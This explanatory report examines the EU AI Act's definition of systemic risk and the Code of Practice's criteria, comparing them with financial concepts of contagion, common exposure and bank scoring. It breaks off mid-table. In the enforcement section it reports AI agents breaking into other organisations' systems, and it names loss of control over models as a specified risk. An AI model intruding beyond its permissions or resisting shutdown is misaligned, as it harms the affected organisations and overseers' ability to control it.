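# Financial and Digital Services Act origins of the EU criteria for systemic AI risk

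## What the EU Code of Practice asks about a systemic risk

The European Union adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) in June 2024. Most of the Act deals with AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate part deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to find, assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that their models create.

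The Act defines systemic risk in one dense sentence. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains more fully how to recognise such a risk. Under the Code, a developer considers, among other things, how widely a harm could spread (scale), how fast it could arrive (velocity), whether it could set off further harms (cascading) and how hard it would be to undo (irreversibility). These four criteria resemble ideas long used in regulating banks and, more recently, online platforms. The Code does not give them equal standing, which matters for any argument about where they came from.

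### The Code and the Commission's powers

Independent experts wrote the Code, and no company has to sign it. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than showing it another way. According to the Code's opening objectives, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial site that reproduces the full text).

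Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the four criteria, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, including Zacherl, wrote in July 2025 that they had drafted it assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It acts through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual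 turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine solely for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand, during inspections, every level of access that the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look suggests an infringement, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

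So far it has used milder means. In October 2026 the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents. The amended text excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, 2026, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Until formal proceedings produce a decision, companies have little guidance beyond the wording of the Act and the Code.

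### Article 3(65), piece by piece

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but the amending text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change this definition. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the amendments also did not postpone the duties for general-purpose AI models.

The definition of systemic risk builds on Article 3(2), which defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. To be systemic, a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that equal or surpass the known capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A capability that two models had last year may be common this year, and a risk that comes with it is then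 arguably no longer specific to the most advanced models, even if it is just as dangerous as before. The chairs treated this link to the most advanced models as the core of the definition.

The Act also presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion calculations). The chairs warned that this threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed and might cover hundreds within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it, or to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The presumption applies to a model as a whole, so it determines which companies must look for systemic risks but not which risks they will find.

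A systemic risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach (how many people or businesses they serve) or from negative effects, which may have happened already or be only "reasonably foreseeable". The effects that count are those on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society in general. On a literal reading, reach alone can make the impact significant. Because foreseeable effects count, a provider has to look for them before any harm happens.

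The definition ends with the words "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain is the line of firms and products from a model's developer to those who build on it and use it. Grammatically, the phrase could describe either the market impact or the negative effects, and the Code applies it to the impact.

Speed is nowhere in the sentence. Neither are chain reactions, nor the difficulty of putting things right.

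### Two tiers of characteristics

Appendix 1 of the Safety and Security chapter, as Zacherl reproduces it, makes the definition more like a checklist. It begins with five types of risk, which are the five interests from Article 3(65) with examples added. The examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals.

Appendix 1.2 then describes the "nature" of systemic risks in two tiers. The upper tier has three essential characteristics, and they restate the law: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Each comes with a reference to Article 3(65). The lower tier has six contributing characteristics, with no reference to any article:

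- Capability-dependent: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at their frontier.
- Reach-dependent: the risk grows with the model's reach.
- High velocity: the risk can materialise rapidly, perhaps faster than anyone can mitigate it.
- Compounding or cascading: the risk can set off further systemic risks, or a chain reaction.
- Difficult or impossible to reverse: the changes last, and undoing them takes "extraordinary effort, resources, or time", if anyone can undo them at all.
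- Asymmetric impact: a few actors or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

The essential characteristics are conditions in the statute itself, so a provider must apply them even if it never signed the Code. The contributing characteristics apply to a provider only through the Code. Of the four criteria, only scale is essential, as propagation at scale. It is also a contributing characteristic, as reach, alongside velocity, cascading and irreversibility. Because propagation at scale is essential, an instant and permanent harm that can never spread beyond one customer is not systemic. A harm that spreads slowly through the value chain may be, even if people could reverse it with ordinary effort.

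The Code leaves open how much the six contributing characteristics should count. Appendix 1.2 contains no weights, thresholds, minimum number or rule for combining them; they only "inform" the identification of risks. One could treat them as evidence for the essential characteristics, since a harm that moves too fast for any countermeasure is more likely to have a significant impact. One could also use them as a separate measure of gravity, to rank risks that have already met the legal conditions. Using them as evidence seems safer, because a voluntary code cannot add conditions to a definition in the Act. Under a recital on interpretation, signatories in doubt should read Appendix 1 in good faith in light of the probability and severity of harm and of Article 3(65). This offers only some help, because Article 3(65) is the definition that was unclear in the first place.

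Irreversibility has no fixed consequence in Appendix 1.2, but in Measure 9.3 of the same chapter it affects how soon a provider must report an incident. The provider has two days if its model led to "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The drafters applied their own scheme to arrive at four specified risks, which they list in Appendix 1.4:

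- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

According to the appendix, the drafters considered the types, nature and sources of risk and took account of international approaches. The appendix does not show how any of the four risks rated on velocity, cascading or irreversibility.

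### How a provider finds a risk outside the four

Measure 2.1 includes the four specified risks for every model that the chapter covers, so a signatory does not have to test whether they are systemic. The characteristics in Appendix 1.2 apply to other risks, which also seem to matter to the regulator. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement, named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks.

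The procedure in Measure 2.1 has three steps:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, starting from the five types. It draws on general information such as research literature and incident databases, on what it knows about this model and similar ones (near misses included), and on anything relevant from the AI Office or from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.
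2. It analyses the relevant characteristics of each risk, such as its nature under Appendix 1.2 and its sources under Appendix 1.3. The sources are a long, open list that runs from a model's ability to operate autonomously to the number of people who use it.
3. It identifies the systemic risks on the basis of that analysis.

Information from the panel could change a provider's list. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026.

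The instruction to identify the systemic risks is one line long in Zacherl's text, but it determines how much the provider has to do. Only for the risks it identifies as systemic must the provider write scenarios, run evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and set criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It may go ahead with the model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. Under a recital on precaution, signatories extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, which favours inclusion. Still, the provider first decides which risks to include, and it has an obvious interest in including few.

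### An invented case: fabricated clinical trials

Suppose a new frontier model can invent all the patient records of a clinical trial so consistently that journals' statistical checks no longer catch the fraud. Paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made scientific articles, could use it to produce fake trials in bulk. Doctors might then prescribe treatments based on studies that never took place.

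The provider would probably look at the specified risks first. Harmful manipulation covers the deception of high-stakes decision-makers, which might include the experts who write treatment guidelines. But the Code refers to "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, and paper mills want fees and have little interest in what cardiologists believe. If the provider decides that the case does not fit, it adds the risk to the list under public health.

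Whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities depends on how the provider describes it, and the Code does not specify how broad or narrow that description should be. If the provider describes the risk as fake papers, it does not meet the criterion, because fake papers are an old problem and much weaker models can write them. If the description is narrowed to fake patient records that statistical forensics cannot detect, the risk may meet the criterion, because it may be that only the most advanced models can produce such records.

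The size of the impact has to be forecast. One corrupted guideline for a common heart drug could affect far more patients than ten in a rare speciality. Foreseeable effects are enough, but there is no numerical threshold to compare the forecast with.

The value chain requirement is harder still to meet. This fraud would spread through journals, reviews and guidelines, and a journal is not obviously part of any AI model's value chain. A strict assessor could decide on that basis that the requirement is not met. A more generous one would point out that the paper mills may reach the model through writing tools other firms have built on it, and that medical chatbots built on the same model may repeat the false results to doctors.

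If the generous assessor's view is accepted, the next step is to consider the contributing characteristics. The risk clearly grows with capability. It is also asymmetric, because a few paper mills could do most of the damage, so wider reach adds little. Velocity looks low because peer review takes months, although a preprint can be online within days. The case for cascading looks strong if one false trial distorts a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) and the meta-analysis distorts a guideline, but it is unclear whether that is a chain reaction or just the way this harm happens. On irreversibility, journals can retract the papers, but somebody then has to trace every review that relied on them, and it is hard to say whether that amounts to "extraordinary effort".

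Two careful assessors could work through this list and reach opposite answers while both following Appendix 1.2. Most of their disagreement would concern the essential characteristics rather than velocity, cascading or irreversibility.

It is therefore unclear why those three are on the list. The Act's definition accounts for propagation at scale but does not mention the others. A banking supervisor would recognise all of them, and "systemic risk" was a financial term long before anyone applied it to AI. Did the Code's drafters take the criteria from finance, from the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, or from somewhere else?

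## Bank contagion and the financial meaning of systemic risk

The meaning of systemic risk in finance has changed. The earliest official definitions describe one bank's failure causing another's. Later ones also cover banks that fail together because they hold the same assets. The definition now in EU law does not mention a chain of failures.

### Payments, netting and the Lamfalussy Report

The *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is better known as the Lamfalussy Report, after the committee's chair, Alexandre Lamfalussy. The committee, made up of central banks from the Group of Ten large industrial economies, studied how banks settle their debts to one another. It defined systemic risk as the danger that one institution becomes illiquid or fails, misses its payments and so causes others to become illiquid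 or fail. An illiquid bank lacks the cash to pay today but may still own plenty of assets, so under this definition a bank can start a chain of failures without being bankrupt.

The committee studied netting. If one bank owes another 100 million today and is due 90 million back, a single payment of 10 million can settle both debts. In a multilateral scheme, each bank settles one balance with a central body, and the committee found that this could cut the value of payments by 80 percent or more in some cases. Because netting reduces what banks owe each other, it also reduces their losses when one of them defaults.

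Netting could also make matters worse. If a court refused to recognise the net amount after a bank failed, the surviving banks would have much more at risk than they had expected, possibly many times more. A multilateral scheme concentrates risk on the central body, which may fail. If the members agree to share losses, a bank can lose money because of a member it has hardly ever dealt with. The committee wanted every multilateral scheme to be able to complete the day's settlements even if the member with the largest net debt could not pay.

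In the same paragraph as its definition, the committee related systemic risk to the tendency of payment systems to pass exposures "suddenly or unexpectedly" from one participant to another, which leaves everyone less able to manage them. This resembles "high velocity" in the EU Code of Practice, although that term refers to how fast a risk materialises rather than how fast trouble moves between banks. The resemblance alone is not evidence that the Code's drafters took the idea from banking.

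The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 provides such evidence. Some countries had a "zero-hour" rule, under which a bank's bankruptcy cancelled its transactions back to midnight on the day it closed. Another bank could receive a payment from it in the morning, pass the money on, and learn in the afternoon that the payment had been cancelled. The Lamfalussy committee had identified this rule as an obstacle to reliable netting. According to the European Parliament's *Banks* (1998), a summary of the final act, the Directive gave netting legal force, made transfer orders irrevocable once they had entered the system, and ruled out retroactive insolvency proceedings.

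The European Commission's *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive on Settlement Finality* (1996) traced the initiative to the Lamfalussy Report, and the European Union (1998) credited the Report in the Directive's first recital with demonstrating the systemic risk in netting. Evidence that the EU's AI rules borrowed from finance should be about as direct as this acknowledgment in the law itself before anyone calls the borrowing documented.

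The Directive also makes it harder to find a financial origin for the irreversibility criterion. It makes payments harder to undo because doubt about whether a payment will stand can itself spread trouble, whereas the Code treats a risk as more serious if its harm is hard to undo. The two rules do not conflict, since one concerns the legal status of a payment and the other a lasting harm, but the first can hardly be the origin of the second.

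### How one default causes another

*Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation* (Kaufman, 1996) describes the common fear that bank failures spread like falling dominoes and bring down solvent banks along with insolvent ones. Whether a particular solvent bank would fall depends on how much its debtors will pay it. That depends in turn on how much their own debtors pay them, and the debts may run in a circle.

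Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work this out for all the banks at once. In their model, each bank pays either what it owes or what it has, including payments from other banks, whichever is less. If a bank cannot pay in full, its creditors share everything it has in proportion to their claims, and its owners get nothing. A clearing payment vector is a set of payments that satisfies these rules for every bank at once.

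Take three banks in a row. A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes its depositors 80. Their outside assets, meaning everything they own apart from claims on one another, are worth 100, 20 and 10. The rule then comes down to three lines:

- A pays the smaller of 100 and the value of its outside assets.
- B pays the smaller of 90 and the sum of 20 and A's payment.
- C pays the smaller of 80 and the sum of 10 and B's payment.

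If nothing goes wrong, A pays B in full and has nothing left. B then has 120, pays C 90 and keeps 30. C has 100, pays its depositors 80 and keeps 20. The amounts B and C keep are their cushions against loss.

Now suppose A's outside assets lose 40 of their value. A has 60 and pays B all of it. This leaves B with 80, which is 10 short of its debt, so B defaults too and pays C the 80. C then has 90, repays its depositors and survives with half its cushion.

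If A loses 60 instead, it can pay only 40. B can then pay only 60. That leaves C with 70, which is 10 less than it owes, so all three banks default.

| Bank | Owes | Has if A loses nothing | Has if A loses 40 | Has if A loses 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 to B | 100 | 60, defaults | 40, defaults |
| B | 90 to C | 120 | 80, defaults | 60, defaults |
| C | 80 to depositors | 100 | 90, survives | 70, defaults |

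A has no cushion, so any loss makes it default. B defaults once A loses more than 30, and C defaults once A loses more than 50, which is the sum of B's and C's cushions. C never lent to A, but C's depositors still depend on the value of A's assets, and they could read C's accounts closely without learning this.

The cascade spreads the loss without enlarging it. When A loses 60, B's owners bear 30 of it, C's owners 20 and C's depositors 10. In a real bankruptcy, legal fees and hurried sales would increase the total loss. Eisenberg and Noe's model calculates all the payments at once, so the result is the same whether the defaults take an afternoon or a year. Cascading and velocity are separate properties, though they tend to occur together in actual crises.

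With three banks in a row, one can start at A and work out each bank's payments in turn. If A or B had also lent money to C, the debts would form a circle and there might be no natural starting point. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a clearing payment vector exists for any pattern of debts, and that under mild conditions there is only one. They also devised an efficient procedure for finding it. One first assumes that every bank pays in full and looks for banks that would still default, then recalculates with their reduced payments, and repeats this until no new bank defaults. With a loss of 60, A defaults in the first round, B in the second and C in the third. The later a bank defaults, the more its failure is due to the failures of others.

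The "mild conditions" exclude odd cases, such as two banks that owe each other 10 and own nothing else. The rule holds if both pay 10, but it also holds if both pay nothing. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems: Properties of Equilibria* (2022) proves that every financial system has exactly one clearing vector under the convention that firms with no outside money pay nothing. The convention is sensible because without any money, nobody can make the first payment.

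### Why dense networks can absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Economists disagreed for years about whether banks are safer with more links to each other or with fewer. Some argued that a bank with many creditors divides its losses among them, so that none loses much. Others compared bank failures to an epidemic, in which every extra contact gives the infection another way to spread.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves that either side can be right, depending on the size of the shock. In its model, every bank owes the other banks the same total amount and has the same total claims on them. Each bank must pay senior creditors, such as depositors, before it pays other banks. One bank then suffers a loss. The paper compares a ring, in which each bank owes all its interbank debt to the next one, with a complete network,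 in which each bank owes the same amount to every other.

The spare money in the whole system is the number of banks multiplied by what each normally has left after paying its senior creditors. If a shock is smaller than this amount, the complete network is the most stable arrangement and the ring is the least stable. If the shock is larger, the complete network becomes as fragile as the ring, and every bank in it defaults. Both results hold only if the debts between banks are large enough to make contagion possible.

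A hypothetical example shows why. Ten banks each have 10 to spare and owe the other banks 200 in total, so the threshold is 100. One bank loses 75. It absorbs 10, and its creditors bear the other 65. In the complete network, its nine creditors lose about 7 each and all survive. In the ring, the next bank bears the whole 65, absorbs 10 and passes on 55. The bank after that passes on 45, and the losses continue around the ring until seven of the ten banks have defaulted.

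If the loss is 120, the first bank uses up its 10 and the other nine have to absorb the remaining 110. That is about 12 each, and they have only 10, so in the complete network all ten default. If the banks instead formed two separate groups of five, with no debts between the groups, all five in the first bank's group would default and the other five would lose nothing.

Dividing the network increases the losses of the first bank's depositors, who are its senior creditors. In the complete network, the other nine banks absorb 90 of the loss with their spare money, and the senior creditors lose only 20. In the divided network, only four other banks contribute, and the senior creditors lose 70. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, weakly connected networks do better under large shocks because the distressed bank's senior creditors bear more of the loss and less of it spreads to other banks.

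In their model, a default is costly in itself because the failing bank has to abandon a long-term project that would have paid off later. The number of defaults therefore matters, whereas in the three-bank example default only determines who bears the loss. They also proved that multiplying all the debts between banks by the same factor makes the system more fragile, however the banks are linked. So even a well-connected system with little debt should not be judged by its number of links alone.

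The theorems depend on how debt works. A bank never pays more than it owes, but it pays less if its losses are large enough, so gains at one bank do not cancel losses at another. Earlier work by Acemoglu and others had studied industries that supply one another. Shocks there add up linearly, and a ring is as stable as any other network whose members are all equally connected. The result about banks therefore does not carry over to every network. Applying it to a network whose members pass on something other than defaulted debt requires showing how that thing spreads and what absorbs it.

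The model is deliberately simple, with banks of equal size, debts fixed in advance, and no panics or rushed sales. It still confirms a 2009 conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that highly connected financial systems may be "robust-yet-fragile". This is awkward for supervisors, because a system may have survived many small shocks thanks to the same links that would spread a large one.

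### Banks that fail together without infecting one another

All these examples involve contagion, the spread of failure from one institution to others through the links between them, which here are debts. Banks that owe each other nothing can also fail at the same time.

Suppose banks D, E and F have never lent to one another, but each holds the same kind of mortgage bond, bought for 100. D owes its depositors 97, and E and F owe theirs 90. If the bonds fall to 85, all three banks become insolvent at once. The cause is a common exposure, which means that many institutions depend on the same thing. Rescuing D would not help E or F, because D did not cause their losses. Several firms that depend on one AI model could be in a similar position.

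If the bonds fall only to 95, D alone is insolvent. But suppose D's administrators sell its bonds quickly to pay its creditors, and this fire sale pushes the price down to 88. E and F, which were solvent before the sale, now each hold bonds worth 88 against debts of 90. Here one bank's failure does cause the others to fail, as in contagion, but it does so by lowering the market price of an asset that all three banks own.

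The distinction matters for policy. After 2008, the United States limited a large financial firm's exposure to any single counterparty, a rule that Acemoglu and colleagues cite as inspired by the network view. Such a limit could have protected B from A, but it would not have helped E or F, whose exposure to D was already zero.

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, complained that the term "is not clearly defined" and distinguished several meanings. Limn's essay on disasters, *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System*, summarises them as a large shock that hits most of the economy almost at once, a chain reaction among connected institutions, and a spillover through weaker and more indirect connections. *Does Bank Regulation Retard or Contribute to Systemic Risk?* ties the indirect kind to information. When one bank fails, people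 learn something about similar banks and may withdraw their money from them, even if those banks have lost nothing.

The definition people usually cite from Kaufman and Scott is broad enough to cover all of this. They wrote of breakdowns in an entire system, rather than in its individual parts, without specifying how the system breaks down. In 1996, Kaufman had defined systemic risk more narrowly, as the probability of cumulative losses from an event that sets off successive losses "along a chain of institutions or markets".

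Schwarcz's *Systemic Risk* (2008) quotes Kaufman's wording as one of three conflicting definitions. They differed on the consequences and on the trigger, which might be any event, a modest shock or a single default. In Schwarcz's own definition, an economic shock causes a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and the chain then makes capital more expensive or harder to obtain. This last condition narrows the concept considerably, because a string of bankruptcies that left everyone else able to borrow as before would not qualify. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a study of the EU's AI and platform rules, attributes Kaufman's sentence to Schwarcz, so readers who come to the subject from AI may mistake it for Schwarcz's own definition.

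Schwarcz also distinguished systemic from systematic risk. Systematic risk is the ordinary risk of a downturn that investors cannot avoid by diversifying, and he thought regulators should be careful not to suppress it, since downturns help markets return to balance. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a common exposure that brings down every bank at once looks much like a severe downturn, at least until lending stops.

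His main example is Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 after Russia defaulted on its bonds. The fund had large contracts with many other institutions, so its default would have hurt them directly. The Federal Reserve worried more that they would all try to close their positions at once, pushing prices down further, and that some markets might stop working for days. It brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. The fund's default threatened to cause both contagion and a fire sale, and it is difficult to say how much of the danger came from each.

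About two thousand American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933, during the Great Depression, and those failures became the standard example of contagion. Yet Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that finds most of the banks failed because of their own weaknesses. A wave of failures looks the same in the statistics under either explanation, so investigators have to reconstruct who owed what to whom, and who owned what, before they can tell contagion from common exposure.

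### Why 2008 changed what supervisors look at

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors mostly assessed the soundness of each bank individually. In 2009 the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, noted that Federal Reserve Chair Ben Bernanke and US Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had both described American regulation as focused on individual institutions.

The three-bank example shows what such supervision can miss. C's supervisor would see that C had lent 90 to B and that B had a comfortable cushion of 30. If a different supervisor were responsible for A, nobody would have the job of checking how A's assets could affect C's depositors. In the bond example, a bank that sells risky bonds when their price falls is acting prudently, as its supervisor would want, but if all the banks sell, they drive the price down for one another.

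Supervisors also cannot count on banks to deal with this by themselves. In a 2013 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues showed that banks take account of how their failure would affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effects further along the network. Schwarcz compared the problem to overgrazing on a common pasture, because each firm gets the full profit from its risk-taking but bears only part of the danger, and so has too little reason to hold back.

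People drew different lessons from the crisis. Charles Plosser, a Federal Reserve official, said in March 2009 that firms which become "too interconnected to fail" threaten stability, a remark that Acemoglu and colleagues quoted when presenting their work. Schwarcz (2010) argued in a lecture that failures of markets, not institutions, had triggered the crisis, so rules aimed only at institutions would miss the source. His concern was closer to shared positions and falling prices. A supervisor who looks at firms one at a time will tend to overlook these as well as the links between firms that concerned Plosser.

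The response was macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable. Central bankers had used the word "macroprudential" in the late 1970s, but after 2008 legislators based institutions on the idea. In Europe, an expert group recommended a European Systemic Risk Council in its 2009 de Larosière Report. Hacker and colleagues recount in an earlier draft of their paper that the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) followed, along with new capital rules that included buffers of extra capital against systemic risk.

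The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) tasks the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) with collecting information, identifying systemic risks and ranking them by priority. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommend remedies. It also works with the EU's financial supervisors to maintain a common set of indicators for measuring systemic risk. The President of the European Central Bank chairs the board.

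It began this work without an agreed definition of systemic risk. *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a review written about six years after Kaufman and Scott's article, found the term as "vague and amorphous" as it had been then. VanHoose (2011) pointed out that macroprudential regulators had to act without a consensus on how to define or measure the risk they were supposed to limit, and warned that the industry they oversee might come to influence them. People who now find the AI Act's definition unclear are raising a problem that has never been fully resolved in finance.

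### The definition now in force

Under Article 2(c) of the ESRB Regulation, a risk is systemic if it could disrupt the financial system and thereby seriously harm both the real economy and the working of the internal market. Since a 2019 amendment, the economy in question may be that of the whole Union or of "one or more of its Member States", so a disruption that seriously harmed only one country's economy could count if it also threatened the internal market. Hacker and colleagues still quote the older version, which did not mention individual countries.

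The definition requires both trouble inside the financial system and serious damage outside it. It does not specify how the first leads to the second, so contagion, common exposure and fire sales all fit. A related provision, the European Union's *Article 22 General provisions on systemic risk*, governs one of the EU's financial supervisory authorities. It is a little more specific about the cause, requiring that the disruption come from "an impairment of all or parts of the financial system".

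Of the four criteria in the AI Code, only scale has an obvious counterpart in Article 2(c), which requires serious consequences for an economy and a market. Cascading is central to the Lamfalussy Report and to Kaufman's 1996 definition, and velocity appears in the Report as the sudden transfer of exposures, but Article 2(c) mentions neither. To derive all four criteria from finance, one would need the literature and the experience of crises as well as the legal text.

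Irreversibility is the hardest feature to find in finance. None of the financial definitions discussed here requires it, and a temporary change can meet Schwarcz's test, which is that capital becomes more expensive or harder to obtain. Hacker and colleagues list potential irreversibility among the common features of systemic risk, but they collected their definitions from nuclear safety and the study of complex systems as well as from finance. The essay in Limn places "extensive and perhaps irreversible harm" in a broader idea of systemic risk, which covers many kinds of disaster and which it distinguishes from the financial idea. If the Code's drafters took irreversibility from an older field, banking is not the most likely source.

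The larger difference from the AI Act is where the risk is located. In the earlier example, A's loss of 60 brought down all three banks. If B had outside assets of 60 instead of 20, A would still default and pay only 40, but B would then have 100 and could pay C in full, so only A would fail. A's assets, debts and loss are the same in both cases, but its failure is systemic only in the first. In finance, systemic risk is a property of the links between firms and of the positions they share, even when one firm's failure sets it off. Article 3(65) of the AI Act starts from the capabilities of a certain class of model, which is rather like trying to identify systemic risk by examining A alone.

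Financial supervisors still had to judge individual firms, because they needed to know which banks to watch most closely. The second sentence of Article 2(c) gives them some room to do so, since it allows that every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree". Treating importance as a matter of degree requires measuring it, and supervisors began scoring banks.

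## Scoring systemically important banks, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of the G20 countries, lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy. A bank is listed if it scores enough points, which mostly measure scale in a broad sense. The score does not include how quickly a bank could fail or how reversible the damage would be. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that had never received a score, collapsed within two days.

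### The three criteria of 2009

In April 2009 the G20 leaders asked how a country could tell which parts of its financial system were systemically important. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (IMF, BIS and FSB, 2009), delivered that October in reply, starts from three criteria. Size is the volume of financial services an institution provides. Substitutability is how far others could provide the same services if it failed. Interconnectedness is how much its distress raises the chance of distress elsewhere. Size and substitutability mostly determine the direct damage, and interconnectedness determines the indirect damage, including contagion.

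According to the guidance, a clean division between systemic and other firms was unlikely. Whether a firm was systemic would depend on the state of the economy, and the guidance warned that a strict cutoff could lead authorities to overlook threats. Small institutions could matter as a group if they were likely to get into trouble at the same time. In a weak economy, even the failure of a fairly unimportant firm could set off a general loss of confidence.

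Below the three main criteria they placed "contributing factors": leverage (how much a firm has borrowed relative to its own money), reliance on short-term borrowing to fund long-term assets, and complexity. The AI Code also lists "contributing" conditions below three main ones. Sorting criteria into main and supporting ones is common, so without a document that connects the two, the similar wording doesn't show that one drew on the other.

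EU financial law, by contrast, borrowed from the IMF, BIS and FSB guidance. It uses the same wording about "an impairment" of the financial system and about importance "to some degree", and a recital of the Regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board mentions the guidance.

### A bank's share of the world total

In 2011, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, turned these ideas into a numerical score. Under the current rules, set out in the committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the score reflects the damage a bank's failure would do, not its likelihood, so a careful bank and a reckless one with the same business get the same score.

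Size, interconnectedness, substitutability, cross-border activity and complexity each count for 20 percent of a bank's score. Cross-border activity is included because the list is global. Complexity had been only a contributing factor in 2009, when the staff found it hard to see as a separate criterion. The Committee made it a category but left out leverage and short-term borrowing, which have more to do with how fast a bank can get into trouble.

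The five categories contain 13 indicators. For each one, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks, which includes the world's 75 largest:

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all sampled banks)

A bank with 3 percent of the total for an indicator scores 300 basis points on it. Each category score is the average of its indicator scores, except that two of the four substitutability indicators count double. The final score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number. A bank that scores above the 130-point cut-off is a global systemically important bank, although supervisors may overrule the result in exceptional cases.

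The score determines how much extra capital the bank needs. Capital here means shareholders' money, measured as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk. The thresholds and percentages come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, and the number of banks in each bucket comes from Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), which reports on the list of 25 November 2026.

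| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The top bucket is meant to discourage growth by showing banks the capital requirement they would face if they entered it. The percentages are minimums, and *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026) notes that national authorities may require more.

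### Deutsche Bank's 218 points

The European Banking Authority (EBA) publishes the indicators for the EU's largest banks. In August 2025 it released the figures for the end of 2024, which supervisors used for the 2025 list (EBA, 2025). The table compares Deutsche Bank's amounts, from the EBA's summary, with the Basel Committee's world totals.

| Category | Indicator | Deutsche Bank (€bn) | All sampled banks (€bn) | Points |
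|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 1,330 | 112,282 | 118 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad | 757 | 26,525 | 285 |
| | Liabilities abroad | 476 | 21,778 | 219 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms | 137.2 | 11,305 | 121 |
| | Debts to financial firms | 148.1 | 11,117 | 133 |
| | Securities issued | 174.6 | 20,204 | 86 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients | 3,757 | 227,864 | 165 |
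| | Payments | 144,609 | 3,448,906 | 419 |
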